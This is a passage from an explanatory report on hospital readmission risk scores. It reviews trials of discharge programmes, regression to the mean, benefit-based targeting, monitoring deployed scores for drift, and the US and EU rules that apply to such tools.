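Suppose a score flags 200 patients, of whom 70 would return without the programme, and a trial shows that the programme prevents 14 of those returns. Even though the score predicts well and the programme works, the score adds nothing if nurses without it could pick 200 patients among whom the programme also prevents 14 returns.

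### Four programmes for high-risk patients

In the Swiss trial TARGET-READ, Donzé and colleagues randomised patients whose HOSPITAL score was 4 or more. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a programme run by the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in Camden, New Jersey. The Coalition chose patients by their recent admissions and a list of health and social problems, without a risk score.

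Two other evaluations were not randomised. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) studied the Transitions Program in northern California at Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its patients. *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions* (Amarasingham, Patel and Toto, 2013) studied a programme at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas.

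| Programme | Design | Who was selected | Outcome | With programme | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET-READ | Randomised, 1,386 patients, 4 hospitals | HOSPITAL score of 4 or more | Return or death in 30 days | 21.0% | 19.3% |
| Camden Coalition | Randomised, 800 patients | Recent admissions and complex needs | Return in 180 days | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Kaiser Transitions Program | Not randomised, 1,539,285 admissions, 21 hospitals | Predicted risk of 25% or more | Return in 30 days | About 24.4% | 26.9% |
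| Parkland heart failure | Not randomised, one hospital | High predicted risk | Return in 30 days, all heart failure patients | 21% | 26% |

The two randomised trials found no benefit, and the two studies without randomisation did.

### TARGET-READ

Of the 692 patients in the programme, 145 died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 134 of the 694 who received usual care. The rate was 1.7 percentage points higher in the programme, with a margin of error from 2.5 points lower to 5.9 points higher. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a 25% relative reduction. Even a 2.5-point decrease would be a relative reduction of only about 13%, so the 20% effect used in the earlier threshold example is unlikely here.

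The score identified high-risk patients reasonably well. About 19% of the patients in usual care died or returned to hospital, compared with roughly 8.5% of patients below the same threshold in the earlier Swiss study of the HOSPITAL score. The discharge nurses also did the work as planned, checking the medicines of 98% of patients and correcting discrepancies for 34%.

The programme did not change how often patients saw a family doctor. Patients in both groups averaged about 1.5 visits in 30 days, even though nurses had planned early visits for the programme group. Donzé and colleagues suggest that the phone calls may also have led to some admissions that patients needed, because at each call nurses advised about 30% of patients to contact a doctor about new or worsening symptoms.

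More patients died in the programme group, 32 compared with 18 (p = 0.04), which the investigators find hard to explain. The programme group happened to include more nursing home residents, and the difference disappeared when they left those residents out. Deaths were one of many secondary outcomes, so chance is a plausible explanation, but it is still a reason to count deaths in any future trial.

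The trial provides little evidence about some of the patients ward staff worry about most. It excluded 644 people who had cognitive impairment or could not give consent, and another 1,012 declined to take part. It also randomised nobody with a score below 4, so it cannot show whether lower-risk patients would have gained more. A 2014 trial that used LACE to choose patients for a "virtual ward" after discharge also found no significant benefit.

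### Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program

Every morning at six, Kaiser's software estimates each inpatient's risk of returning or dying within 30 days of discharge. Its five-input model ranked patients slightly better than LACE on the same data (AUROC 0.756 against 0.729). Case managers phone patients with a risk of 25% or more during the month after discharge, and under the protocol, patients at 45% or more get more intensive contact. Kaiser's leaders chose these thresholds to fit the available staff. The 21 hospitals joined one after another between January 2016 and May 2017, and the software flagged 19.5% of discharges after that.

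Marafino and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. One was a difference-in-differences analysis, which compared the change over time among flagged patients with the change among patients below the threshold. By this estimate, the odds of readmission fell by 9% and the readmission rate by 2.5 percentage points, so Kaiser had to flag about 40 patients to prevent one readmission.

Among patients above the threshold, the unadjusted readmission rate fell only slightly, from 26.9% before the programme to 26.5% afterwards. The estimated 2.5-point reduction therefore depends on the assumption that the rate would have risen without the programme. That is reasonable, since Kaiser's patients were becoming sicker, but the data are not enough to prove it.

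A regression discontinuity analysis avoids that assumption. Patients with predicted risks of 24.9% and 25.1% are nearly alike, but case managers call only the second group. Readmissions were 2.7 points lower just above the threshold than just below it. This is the best evidence that the programme worked, although it applies only to patients near the threshold.

Case managers enrolled only 35.7% of flagged patients. If the programme's whole effect came through those patients, it lowered their risk by about seven percentage points, or a quarter, which is a large effect for a series of phone calls. The investigators estimated a reduction of 3.8 points for enrolled patients near the threshold, so the effect per enrolled patient is uncertain. They also cite AIRTIGHT, a randomised trial of a similar programme for patients with predicted risks above 20%. The trial enrolled 25.2% of eligible patients,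 and its estimated relative reduction was roughly 10%.

At Kaiser, high scores did not appear to keep patients in hospital longer, as flagged patients' stays became about 12 hours shorter relative to other patients' stays. The death rate did not change overall, but it fell by 0.7 percentage points among patients near the 25% threshold, a fall that was only just statistically significant.

For patients with a predicted risk above 45%, the programme had no clear effect on readmissions (odds ratio 0.97, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.06). Marafino and colleagues take this as a sign that the highest-risk patients benefit less, but the margin includes the overall odds ratio of 0.91, so these patients may have benefited as much as patients overall. Comparing patients just above and just below 45% doesn't show whether the highest-risk patients benefit less, because both groups were in the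 programme. The high-risk and medium-risk groups were meant to receive different intensities of support, but enrolled patients averaged 5.8 and 5.6 contacts respectively.

### Heart failure patients in Dallas

According to HealthExec's *Study: EMR-based risk stratification can reduce heart failure readmissions*, Parkland's software gathered 29 clinical, social, behavioural and utilisation factors from the electronic record and estimated the patient's risk within 24 hours of a heart failure admission. Staff then focused mostly existing resources on the patients at highest risk.

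After adjustment, the odds of readmission for heart failure patients were 27% lower than before the programme. Readmissions after pneumonia and heart attack, which the programme did not cover, hardly changed. That comparison helps rule out hospital-wide trends as the cause, but not other changes in heart failure care or in the patients admitted with heart failure.

Amarasingham published a number needed to treat of 20, calculated from 45 fewer readmissions among 913 heart failure patients. Only 228 of the 913 received the extra care, so if the programme caused the whole fall, it prevented one readmission for every five patients treated. Even if half of the 228 would otherwise have been readmitted, the programme would have had to prevent about 40% of their readmissions, more than twice the average in the review of 42 trials. Some of the fall probably had another cause.

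### Regression to the mean

The Camden programme was more intensive than any of the others. For each patient, nurses, social workers and health workers made an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls and went along to 2.5 medical appointments. The trial still found no effect on readmissions within 180 days. Its margin of error rules out a reduction of more than 6 percentage points from the control group's 62%.

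The share of the Coalition's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell just as steeply in the control group. The Coalition would have appeared very successful if it had looked only at its own patients.

This is regression to the mean. People enter such programmes when their use of hospitals is unusually high, and part of that peak is temporary, so their use tends to fall whatever anyone does. If $\mu$ is the average number of admissions in a population and $\rho$ is the correlation between one period and the next, a group with an average of $y$ admissions in the first period can expect roughly

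$$\mu + \rho\,(y - \mu)$$

in the next. With an average of 0.2 admissions per half-year and a correlation of 0.4, patients who had 1.8 admissions in the past six months would have about 0.84 in the next six. That is a fall of more than half with no programme at all.

The choice of baseline matters just as much, because the same programme and patients can show a large improvement or a large deterioration depending on which earlier months an analyst picks. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared the six months after enrolment with a period 12 to 18 months before it, they found that the share of programme patients with an admission had risen by 29 percentage points.

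The trial doesn't show that such help is useless for everyone. Only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven, because some had no stable housing or phone and doctors had few free appointments. A later analysis, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more. However, patients who keep appointments with a care team may also have more settled lives, and the analysis had to estimate which control patients would have participated if they had been offered the same help.

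Hospitals still publish results without a control group. Kennedy reports in *Predictive Analytics Tool Identifies Readmission Risk, Reduces Costs* that Corewell Health, a Michigan health system, credits an initiative begun in January 2021 with preventing 200 readmissions and saving $5 million, or $25,000 per readmission. Care coordinators used predicted risks to plan each patient's first month after discharge. The article describes no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 200 readmissions would have been avoided anyway.

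Comparing actual readmissions with the number a score predicted is better than comparing patients with their own past, but only if the score is calibrated. In Lucerne, Epic's model predicted a readmission rate of 8.3%, but the actual rate was 5.1%. Across 6,250 discharges, an error of that size would make it look as if a hospital had prevented 200 readmissions, even if it had done nothing.

One remedy is to observe patients before the programme starts. The Dutch *Hotspotters Project*, a trial for people with problems in several areas of life, has control periods of two to eight months before support begins, so that the investigators can see how much care use falls without it.

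### PRISMATIC: a score without a programme

Researchers in south Wales tested what happens when doctors get a score and little else. Software called PRISM sorted the patients of 32 general practices into four groups by their risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. PRISM covers everyone registered with a practice and any emergency admission, so the results apply only indirectly to scores for readmission after discharge.

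Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, used a stepped wedge design. All the practices began without the software and received it in phases, in random order. During the rollout, the investigators could compare practices that had it with practices still waiting, which separates the software's effect from changes that affected every practice.

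Across 230,099 participants, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department attendances by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. The cost to the health service rose by £76 per patient, with a margin of error from £46 to £106. Deaths did not change, according to a summary by NIHR, the British research body that funded the trial. The software cost about 12p per person per year, according to the same summary, so nearly all of the £76 was spent on extra care.

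The same summary reports a larger difference in the share of patients who had at least one emergency admission, which was 7.1% with PRISM and 4.7% without it. These shares probably partly reflect how long practices spent in each phase, so the 1% rise in the admission rate is the more reliable figure.

The software seems to have sorted patients correctly. Doctors told the researchers that it made them more aware of high-risk patients, but community services were limited and there was often no alternative to hospital. It is also unclear whether the practices had a plan for the patients it identified. A doctor with nothing else to offer may be quicker to send a patient to hospital after learning that she is in the highest-risk group. Practices were also being paid to identify high-risk patients, which may have changed how they used the score.

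Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* that the trial led Wales to halt its planned roll-out, which they estimate saved £220 million a year. Between 2014 and 2017, England had already put more than £480 million into a scheme that used risk scores. Their paper sets out the plan for PRISMATIC 2, which will compare trends in emergency admissions across about 205 areas of England before and after each area approved a tool. The study's results do not appear to be out yet.

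### Choosing patients by predicted benefit

Benefit-based targeting means choosing patients by how much a programme is likely to help them. For a patient with characteristics $x$, the predicted benefit is the difference between the two risks that prediction under intervention gives:

$$\tau(x) = P(\text{return} \mid x, \text{no programme}) - P(\text{return} \mid x, \text{programme})$$

A simple way to estimate a patient's benefit from the programme is to train one model on patients who did not have it and another on patients who did. The analyst predicts a new patient's risk with both models and subtracts the second result from the first. If the woman with pneumonia has a predicted risk of 20% without the programme and 15% with it, her predicted benefit is five percentage points.

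Patients at the highest risk would gain most if the programme cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, but it may help some patients more than others. A person with advanced cancer may already have a specialist team that calls her every week, and her next admission may be unavoidable. One conversation could prevent a dangerous mistake by a lower-risk patient who started insulin yesterday. The table shows four invented groups of 100 patients.

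| Group | Return without programme | Return with programme | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer, under a specialist team | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Heart failure, confused by new medicines | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Just started on insulin | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Recovering from pneumonia, family at home | 8 | 7 | 1 |

With 200 places, a hospital that selects patients by risk enrols the cancer and heart failure patients and prevents 10 readmissions. If it selects them by benefit, it enrols the heart failure and insulin patients and prevents 14.

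Benefit is much harder to predict than risk. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme, so analysts can never check the prediction for an individual patient. They can only group patients by predicted benefit and compare those who had the programme with similar patients who did not. The predicted benefit is also the difference between two models' predictions, so it includes errors from both. If each model is typically wrong by three points, the difference is typically wrong by about four, which is as large as many of the benefits being estimated. And if nurses chose whom to enrol in the past, the models have the same bias as any comparison of enrolled and unenrolled patients.

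A benefit score is also specific to the programme it was built from. In *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022) built one from a case management programme for mostly high-risk patients at UW Health in Wisconsin. They then used it to choose patients for a new programme in which each nurse had about three times as many patients. High-risk patients with high benefit scores had fewer unplanned hospital events than matched patients outside the programme, but moderate-risk patients with equally high scores did no better than their matches.

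### Kaiser's randomised test

Kaiser then built a benefit score for the large group of patients the Transitions Program had left out because their predicted risk was below 25%. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025) reports the test. The score's two models used the same five inputs as the risk score and learned from about 300 days of records on either side of each hospital's start date. Few low-risk patients had received the calls by then, so the score's estimates for them are probably extrapolated from how higher-risk patients responded, and that kind of extrapolation failed in Wisconsin.

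Between May and December 2022, the electronic record at 19 hospitals randomly assigned 9,959 low-risk patients with high predicted benefit to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 378 of 4,902 patients in the programme (7.7%) returned, compared with 415 of 5,057 in usual care (8.2%). The relative risk was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07), so the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, Kaiser would need to refer about 200 such patients to prevent one return.

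Other figures from the same trial are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse:

| Analysis | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised, readmission | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| Everyone randomised, readmission or death | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Only patients likely to enrol, readmission | 7.3% | 7.7% |

The last row comes from an analysis that dropped patients in both groups who probably would not have enrolled, according to a statistical model. This matters because many patients declined, and case managers closed other referrals as unsuitable. The top row is the main result because it keeps all patients in their randomly assigned groups. For readmission or death among likely enrollees, the paper reports 7.7% and 8.3%, but its counts (261 of 3,579 and 287 of 3,702) give 7.3% and 7.8%. The reported percentages seem to be copied from the main analysis.

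The trial was too small. Its planners aimed for about 9,000 patients in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction in readmissions. That would be enough if about 25% of patients returned to hospital, as in the original high-risk programme. At the trial's readmission rate of 8.2%, the chance was about one in three, and raising it to 80% would have required nearly 17,000 patients in each group.

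Marafino and colleagues also emphasise a change among low-risk patients. Before the trial, these patients returned 0.97 times as often as the risk model predicted. The ratio was 0.79 during the trial and 0.81 afterwards, when every eligible patient got a referral. The programme can explain only a little of this drop. If it cut readmissions by 6% in half of the patients, it would have lowered the ratio from 0.97 to about 0.94. Extending it to everyone should then have lowered the ratio slightly further, but the ratio did not fall.

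Before the trial, 12.5% of low-risk patients referred to the programme returned to hospital or died, compared with 9.9% of comparable patients who were not referred. This was probably because staff referred the patients who worried them most.

The trial tested the programme only in patients with a high predicted benefit, so it could not show whether patients with a low predicted benefit would have gained less, as the score predicts.

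### A direct comparison in Medicaid

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026), by Sheth, Anders and colleagues, compares choosing patients by predicted risk with choosing them by predicted benefit. It covers 9,266 Medicaid patients of clinics in Washington State, all from the 30% at highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or admission. Every clinic began by ranking patients in this group by risk. In September 2024, one group of clinics switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. The outreach staff did not know which method had produced their lists.

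The benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, refused prescriptions, missed medicines or a recent loss of food security. The top thirds of the benefit and risk rankings had only 20.4% of patients in common. Two unrelated rankings would share a third of the patients in their top thirds, or a fifth if the overlap is measured against everyone in either top third, so predicted benefit did not rise with predicted risk in this group.

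Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and admissions per 1,000 patients per month than expected (uncertainty range 72 to 113). The expected rate was 187.5, so changing the order of names on a list appears to have roughly halved these visits and admissions across the whole group.

The overall estimate of about 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month is hard to believe. Staff engaged only 2,845 patients, or 31%, and the estimated effect among them was 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 per month. Spread over the whole group, that comes to 64. The other 28 or so would have to come from patients who never completed a contact with the programme. Clinics also joined each group according to their readiness rather than at random, and an unmeasured factor associated 1.5-fold with both the switch and the outcome could explain the result. All but one of the investigators work for Waymark,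 the company that ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm. Most of the reduction was in emergency department visits, and the patients were 32 on average, so the result would need confirming among older people leaving hospital.

### A trial that would test the score itself

Most of these designs cannot show how much the score itself contributes. TARGET-READ randomised patients whom the score had already flagged, so both groups had been selected using it. Kingston and colleagues make the same criticism of most comparative studies of emergency admission scores.

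A hospital can find out at which scores a programme works by randomising patients across the whole range, including low scores, and checking whether the effect grows with predicted risk or predicted benefit. To test whether the score itself is useful, the hospital needs to compare ways of filling the same number of places in the same programme. In a cluster-randomised trial, for example, some wards could fill their places by score and others by nurses' judgement, and investigators could then count readmissions and deaths among all discharged patients, enrolled or not.

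Such a trial has to be large. The hospital in the earlier example has 150 readmissions per 1,000 discharges, and filling 200 places by score prevents 14 of them. If nurses filled the same places no better than chance, they would enrol 30 patients who would otherwise return and prevent six readmissions. The readmission rate would be 13.6% using the score and 14.4% using the nurses' choices. A trial needs about 30,000 discharges in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more if it randomises whole wards.

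Kaiser introduced its programme one hospital at a time and had 411,507 discharges in the three years after the programme began. If it had randomised the order of the hospitals, the roll-out would have been a stepped wedge trial at little extra cost, though it would have tested the score and the calls together.

A smaller trial is possible if nurses draw up their list before they see the scores. Patients on both the nurses' list and the score's list get the programme, and patients on neither do not. The hospital randomises only patients who are on one list but not the other, following the score for some and the nurses for the rest. In the example, about 40 patients per 1,000 discharges would be on both lists and about 320 on only one. Among those 320, the readmission rate would be 19.0% if the hospital followed the score and 21.5% if it followed the nurses. Detecting that difference would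 take about 8,100 such patients, or roughly 25,000 discharges.

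## Monitoring a deployed score and the rules that apply

A trial shows how a score and its programme worked while the trial ran. The hospital's patients, laboratory systems and staffing keep changing afterwards, so the score can lose accuracy without anyone noticing. This is called drift. Regulators leave most of the checking to hospitals. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European authorities stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the systems and expertise to detect it routinely.

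### A silent run before launch

In a silent run, the software scores real patients in the live record system, but staff do not see the results. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of the run depends on how common the outcome is and how long the prediction window is. Suppose a hospital discharges 500 patients a month and 15% return within 30 days. Collecting 200 readmissions, about the minimum for a calibration curve, takes almost three months, and the last patients need another 30 days of follow-up. If the score predicts 7-day returns and only 5% of patients return that soon, collecting 200 readmissions takes eight months.

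Running the score on live data can reveal faults that don't show up in old records. An analyst can recalculate each score later from the completed record and compare it with the live one. If the two differ, an input probably arrived too late for the live calculation. The hospital can also count how many patients the score would flag on each ward and compare that with the number of places in its programme.

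A silent run also lets the hospital measure calibration before staff act on the score. The hospital will need that baseline later, because a programme that prevents readmissions makes a correct model seem to overestimate risk. When the vendor supplies a new version, the hospital should run it silently alongside the old one before switching.

### What to check, and how often

The limits in this table are examples. A hospital should choose its own before launch, so nobody can adjust them to fit a disappointing result.

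| Check | How often | Example of a trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Daily, by software | The share of missing haemoglobin results doubles | Repair the data feed; pause the score if it depends on that input |
| Alert volume | Weekly | The flagged share is 5 points above plan for two weeks | Look for a change in patients or inputs before moving the threshold |
| Calibration | Monthly or quarterly, depending on size | Readmissions fall outside the expected range twice running | Check whether the programme explains the gap, then consider recalibrating |
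| Staff response | Monthly | Fewer than half of flagged patients get the programme | Ask staff why; change places or workflow |
| Subgroups | Yearly | A gap in missed patients exceeds the agreed limit | Check inputs and calibration for that group |
| Outcomes | Quarterly | Deaths or length of stay rise among flagged patients | Review charts; stop the score if it may be the cause |

Alert volume gives the earliest warning because it can be measured without waiting for outcomes. If a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and flags 25% of them, chance usually moves that share by less than three percentage points either way, so a jump to 30% stands out within a month. Checking calibration takes much longer. A report on January's discharges cannot be complete until early March, when the 30-day readmission window closes for the last of those patients.

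Input checks should also look for values that barely vary between patients. The version of Epic's readmission model that Duke University's three hospitals used includes whether a patient has ever had an order for an electrocardiogram. Gallagher and colleagues point out that almost every patient admitted at Duke has one, so the input probably doesn't help predict who will return.

### How many readmissions a monthly check needs

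The simplest calibration check divides the number of patients who returned by the number the model predicted. Chance alone moves this ratio from month to month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of size $d$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about

$$E = (1-p)\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

predicted readmissions, where $p$ is the readmission rate. At a rate of 11%, close to Duke's, the formula gives these figures:

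| Change to detect | Readmissions needed | Discharges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (from 11% to 12.1%) | 700 | 6,300 |
| 20% (from 11% to 13.2%) | 175 | 1,600 |
| 30% (from 11% to 14.3%) | 80 | 700 |

A hospital needs roughly 175 expected readmissions to tell a 20% change from noise. Duke's largest hospital had 8,308 readmissions in 24 months, or about 346 a month, which is enough for a monthly check. Duke's smallest had 1,905, or about 79 a month, so it would have to pool more than two months of data. To detect a 10% change, the largest hospital would need two months of data and the smallest almost nine.

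Frequent checks produce false alarms. If three hospitals each check monthly, they make 36 comparisons a year, and with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, they can expect about two a year. Widening the limits to three standard errors cuts this to about one in ten years across the three sites, but a hospital then needs about 330 readmissions to detect a 20% change. Small groups take the longest to check. A group that accounts for 5% of the large hospital's readmissions has about 17 a month, so collecting the 175 readmissions for a subgroup check would take ten months.

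### What Duke's monitoring found

Duke set the cut-offs for its four-hourly score at 21 points for red and 14 for yellow. In the first quarter of 2018, the highest-scoring quarter of patients were red and the next quarter were yellow. That version of Epic's model accepted only fixed cut-offs, so if scores had risen over time, there would have been more red patients than the available staff could help.

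A group of hospital doctors, case managers, operations staff, statisticians and informatics specialists met every quarter to review a standard report on scores, readmissions, ranking, calibration and the help patients received. Over 112,409 discharges in 2018 and 2019, they saw no need to move the cut-offs. The AUROC varied by less than 7%, and the readmission rate was stable.

Staff used the score on general medicine wards, where patients are sicker than average, but the cut-offs came from all adult patients. Duke could not set a separate threshold for each service. The published error rates imply that 37% to 39% of general medicine patients were red at some point in their stay, far more than the 25% that staff thought they could help. An alert-volume check that reported only the hospital-wide share would not have shown the excess on general medicine wards.

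The score did worse among cancer patients. At the main hospital, its AUROC for oncology patients was 0.611, and about half of them were in the red category. At one community hospital the AUROC was 0.513, about as good as guessing, but the published percentages could have come from as few as 35 discharges with seven readmissions, which would be too few to judge a model by.

At the main hospital, green patients made up half of all discharges and were readmitted about 5% of the time. They still accounted for more than a fifth of all readmissions.

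The record of staff response is the weakest part of the monitoring. At the main hospital, 66% of general medicine patients received some help, but nearly half of all patients had transport arranged, which is ordinary discharge work. Only 1% were referred to Duke's outpatient case management service, although 39% were flagged red. The published table omits follow-up visits within seven days and phone calls within 48 hours, two of the responses a red flag was meant to prompt. It also groups patients by the help they received, not by colour, so it cannot show how often a red flag led to action.

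Gallagher's group judged each patient by the highest score of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. A case manager on day two sees only the current score, and a score has more chances to cross 21 during a long stay. A hospital that copies Duke's report should test the score as it stands when staff are expected to act. It should also check the paper's AUROCs for the two community hospitals, which are swapped between the two results tables.

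### A readmission model over ten years

A readmission model that stayed stable for two years at Duke may still lose accuracy over ten. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013 and tracked them through 2023, using 1.7 million surgical cases in total. The models predicted readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days. They ran on past records and no clinician used them, so these scores did not cause the programme effects that complicate live monitoring.

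The readmission model drifted most. A software detector monitored its calibration by comparing recent errors with earlier ones and raising an alarm when errors had grown. The detector also identified the stretch of recent cases that reflected current conditions, and the team used those cases to update the model. They then chose the smallest adequate change with a statistical test. The options ranged from leaving the model alone, to fitting a new intercept, to a more flexible recalibration.

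This process recalibrated the readmission model six times: twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery. Recalibration restored accuracy and calibration to their original levels or better, but it lowered sensitivity below its original level.

The fall probably occurred because recalibration moved patients back below the fixed threshold of 8.8%. Readmissions had dropped from 9.3% of cases to 7.3% over the period, so the original model had come to overestimate risk and flag more patients, both those who returned and those who did not. A hospital that recalibrates should therefore recount its flagged patients the same day and decide again whether the threshold suits the programme.

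Recalibration had mixed effects on subgroups. For readmission, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened over time in the original model, and updating returned it almost to its starting size. Calibration improved more for men, who had about nine-tenths of the operations, and in later years the calibration gap between the sexes tended to be larger with updating than without it, though not significantly. The gaps between Black and White patients barely changed. Davis and colleagues conclude that a fairness check at launch is not enough, which is a good reason to repeat the subgroup report after each recalibration as well as every year.

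More frequent updating can help when predictions do not change care. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that a model predicting whether children in the emergency department will be admitted had a calibration intercept of 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 with none, where 0 is ideal. Automatic retraining is riskier for a readmission score when the programme that uses it prevents some of the readmissions it predicts.

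### Who can change the threshold or stop the score

Duke's working group could adjust the cut-offs, but Gallagher and colleagues do not name anyone who could stop the score between the group's quarterly meetings. A fault that appeared the day after a meeting could have affected patients for three months. The power to stop the score is better kept separate from the power to change cut-offs, because a broken data feed, unlike a cut-off change, cannot wait for the next meeting.

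A small group that includes the doctor and the nurse who lead the programme, a case manager and a statistician should control the threshold. The threshold determines how many patients get help and which patients go without it, so neither the vendor nor the data team should be able to change it alone. For each change, the group should record the date, the reason, and the expected change in flagged patients and in missed readmissions.

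Any member of that group, or the senior clinician on duty, should be able to pause the score at once. Reasons to pause include a failed key input, a sudden unexplained change in alert volume, and a report that staff withheld care because of a low score. Davis and colleagues report that a hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis model early in the coronavirus pandemic, after alerts rose by 43% as the mix of patients changed.

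Pausing a score should not end the programme. Staff can use LACE or nurses' judgement until the group restores the score, and patients already enrolled should keep their calls. For problems that develop slowly, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review about kidney disease, recommends setting the limits in advance and escalating in steps, first updating the intercept and slope, then retraining partially, then retraining fully. Adjusting the model will not fix a programme that does not reach flagged patients or does not help those it reaches, and in those cases the group should be able to retire the score.

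### US device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its current guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency applies the law. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

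1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, and so not rely mainly on the software.

None of FDA's examples is a readmission score, but some are similar. Software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings is a device, because FDA considers its output specific and the decision urgent. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant from a patient's clinical characteristics, if a professional reviews the result and uses it for planning.

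A 30-day score that uses diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions to plan a discharge is much more like the transplant example, so FDA would probably not regulate it. That could change if a developer added readings from a wearable monitor, turned the score into an alarm about the next 24 hours, or showed it directly to patients. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, whom the guidance defines as people with a licence, registration or certification. A hospital that gives the score to unlicensed care coordinators should take legal advice.

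A product can also lose its exemption if clinicians cannot see the basis for its recommendations. FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used, how independent its test data were, or what drove the recommendation. Epic did not allow Duke to publish its model's inputs, but this condition concerns what the clinician using the software can see, and Duke's staff display apparently did list the inputs.

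### The transparency rule that ends on December 28

Federal certification of electronic record systems has required more openness than device law. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification, and its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, set conditions for predictive tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that these conditions apply to tools supplied as part of certified software. They cover a readmission score that comes with the record system, but not a model the hospital built itself or LACE on paper.

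Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in health care. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, how the developer tested it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks.

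ONC proposed dropping this "model card" in its HTI-5 rule, which would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final version removes only 14 but still abolishes the model card and the risk management duty. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the publication date as October 28, 2026, and the effective date as December 28, so the HTI-1 duties remain in force until then.

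ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the work discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some replied that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. For a readmission score, this argument is stronger than ONC's, because the people who decide whether to recalibrate the score are the ones who need to know about its training data.

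Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital can also ask for current cards before December 28 and keep copies.

### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every American hospital. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or on paper. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

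A readmission score used to decide who gets a home visit almost certainly falls under this rule because it supports decisions about care, even if FDA does not regulate it. Hospitals have to identify Epic's model because it uses age. LACE does not use age, sex or race, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to how staff use it. The rule sets no numerical limit for gaps between groups. A dated subgroup report, with a record of what the hospital did about any gap, is good evidence of reasonable effort.

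The end of the model card makes this duty harder to meet. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of demographic data among the facts developers must disclose. From December 28, a hospital may have to rely on its contract with a vendor to find out whether the vendor's score uses such data.

### Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, which can include predicting the course of a disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The regulation would probably cover a score sold to guide an individual patient's discharge care, but not one that only forecasts how many beds a hospital will need. Hospitals that build software for their own patients are partly exempt if they meet conditions on documentation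 and quality control.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that require independent assessment. Makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data and keep technical records. Hospitals that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them, monitor them and keep their logs. A machine-learning readmission score in class IIa would be high-risk, but a points table added up by hand would not.

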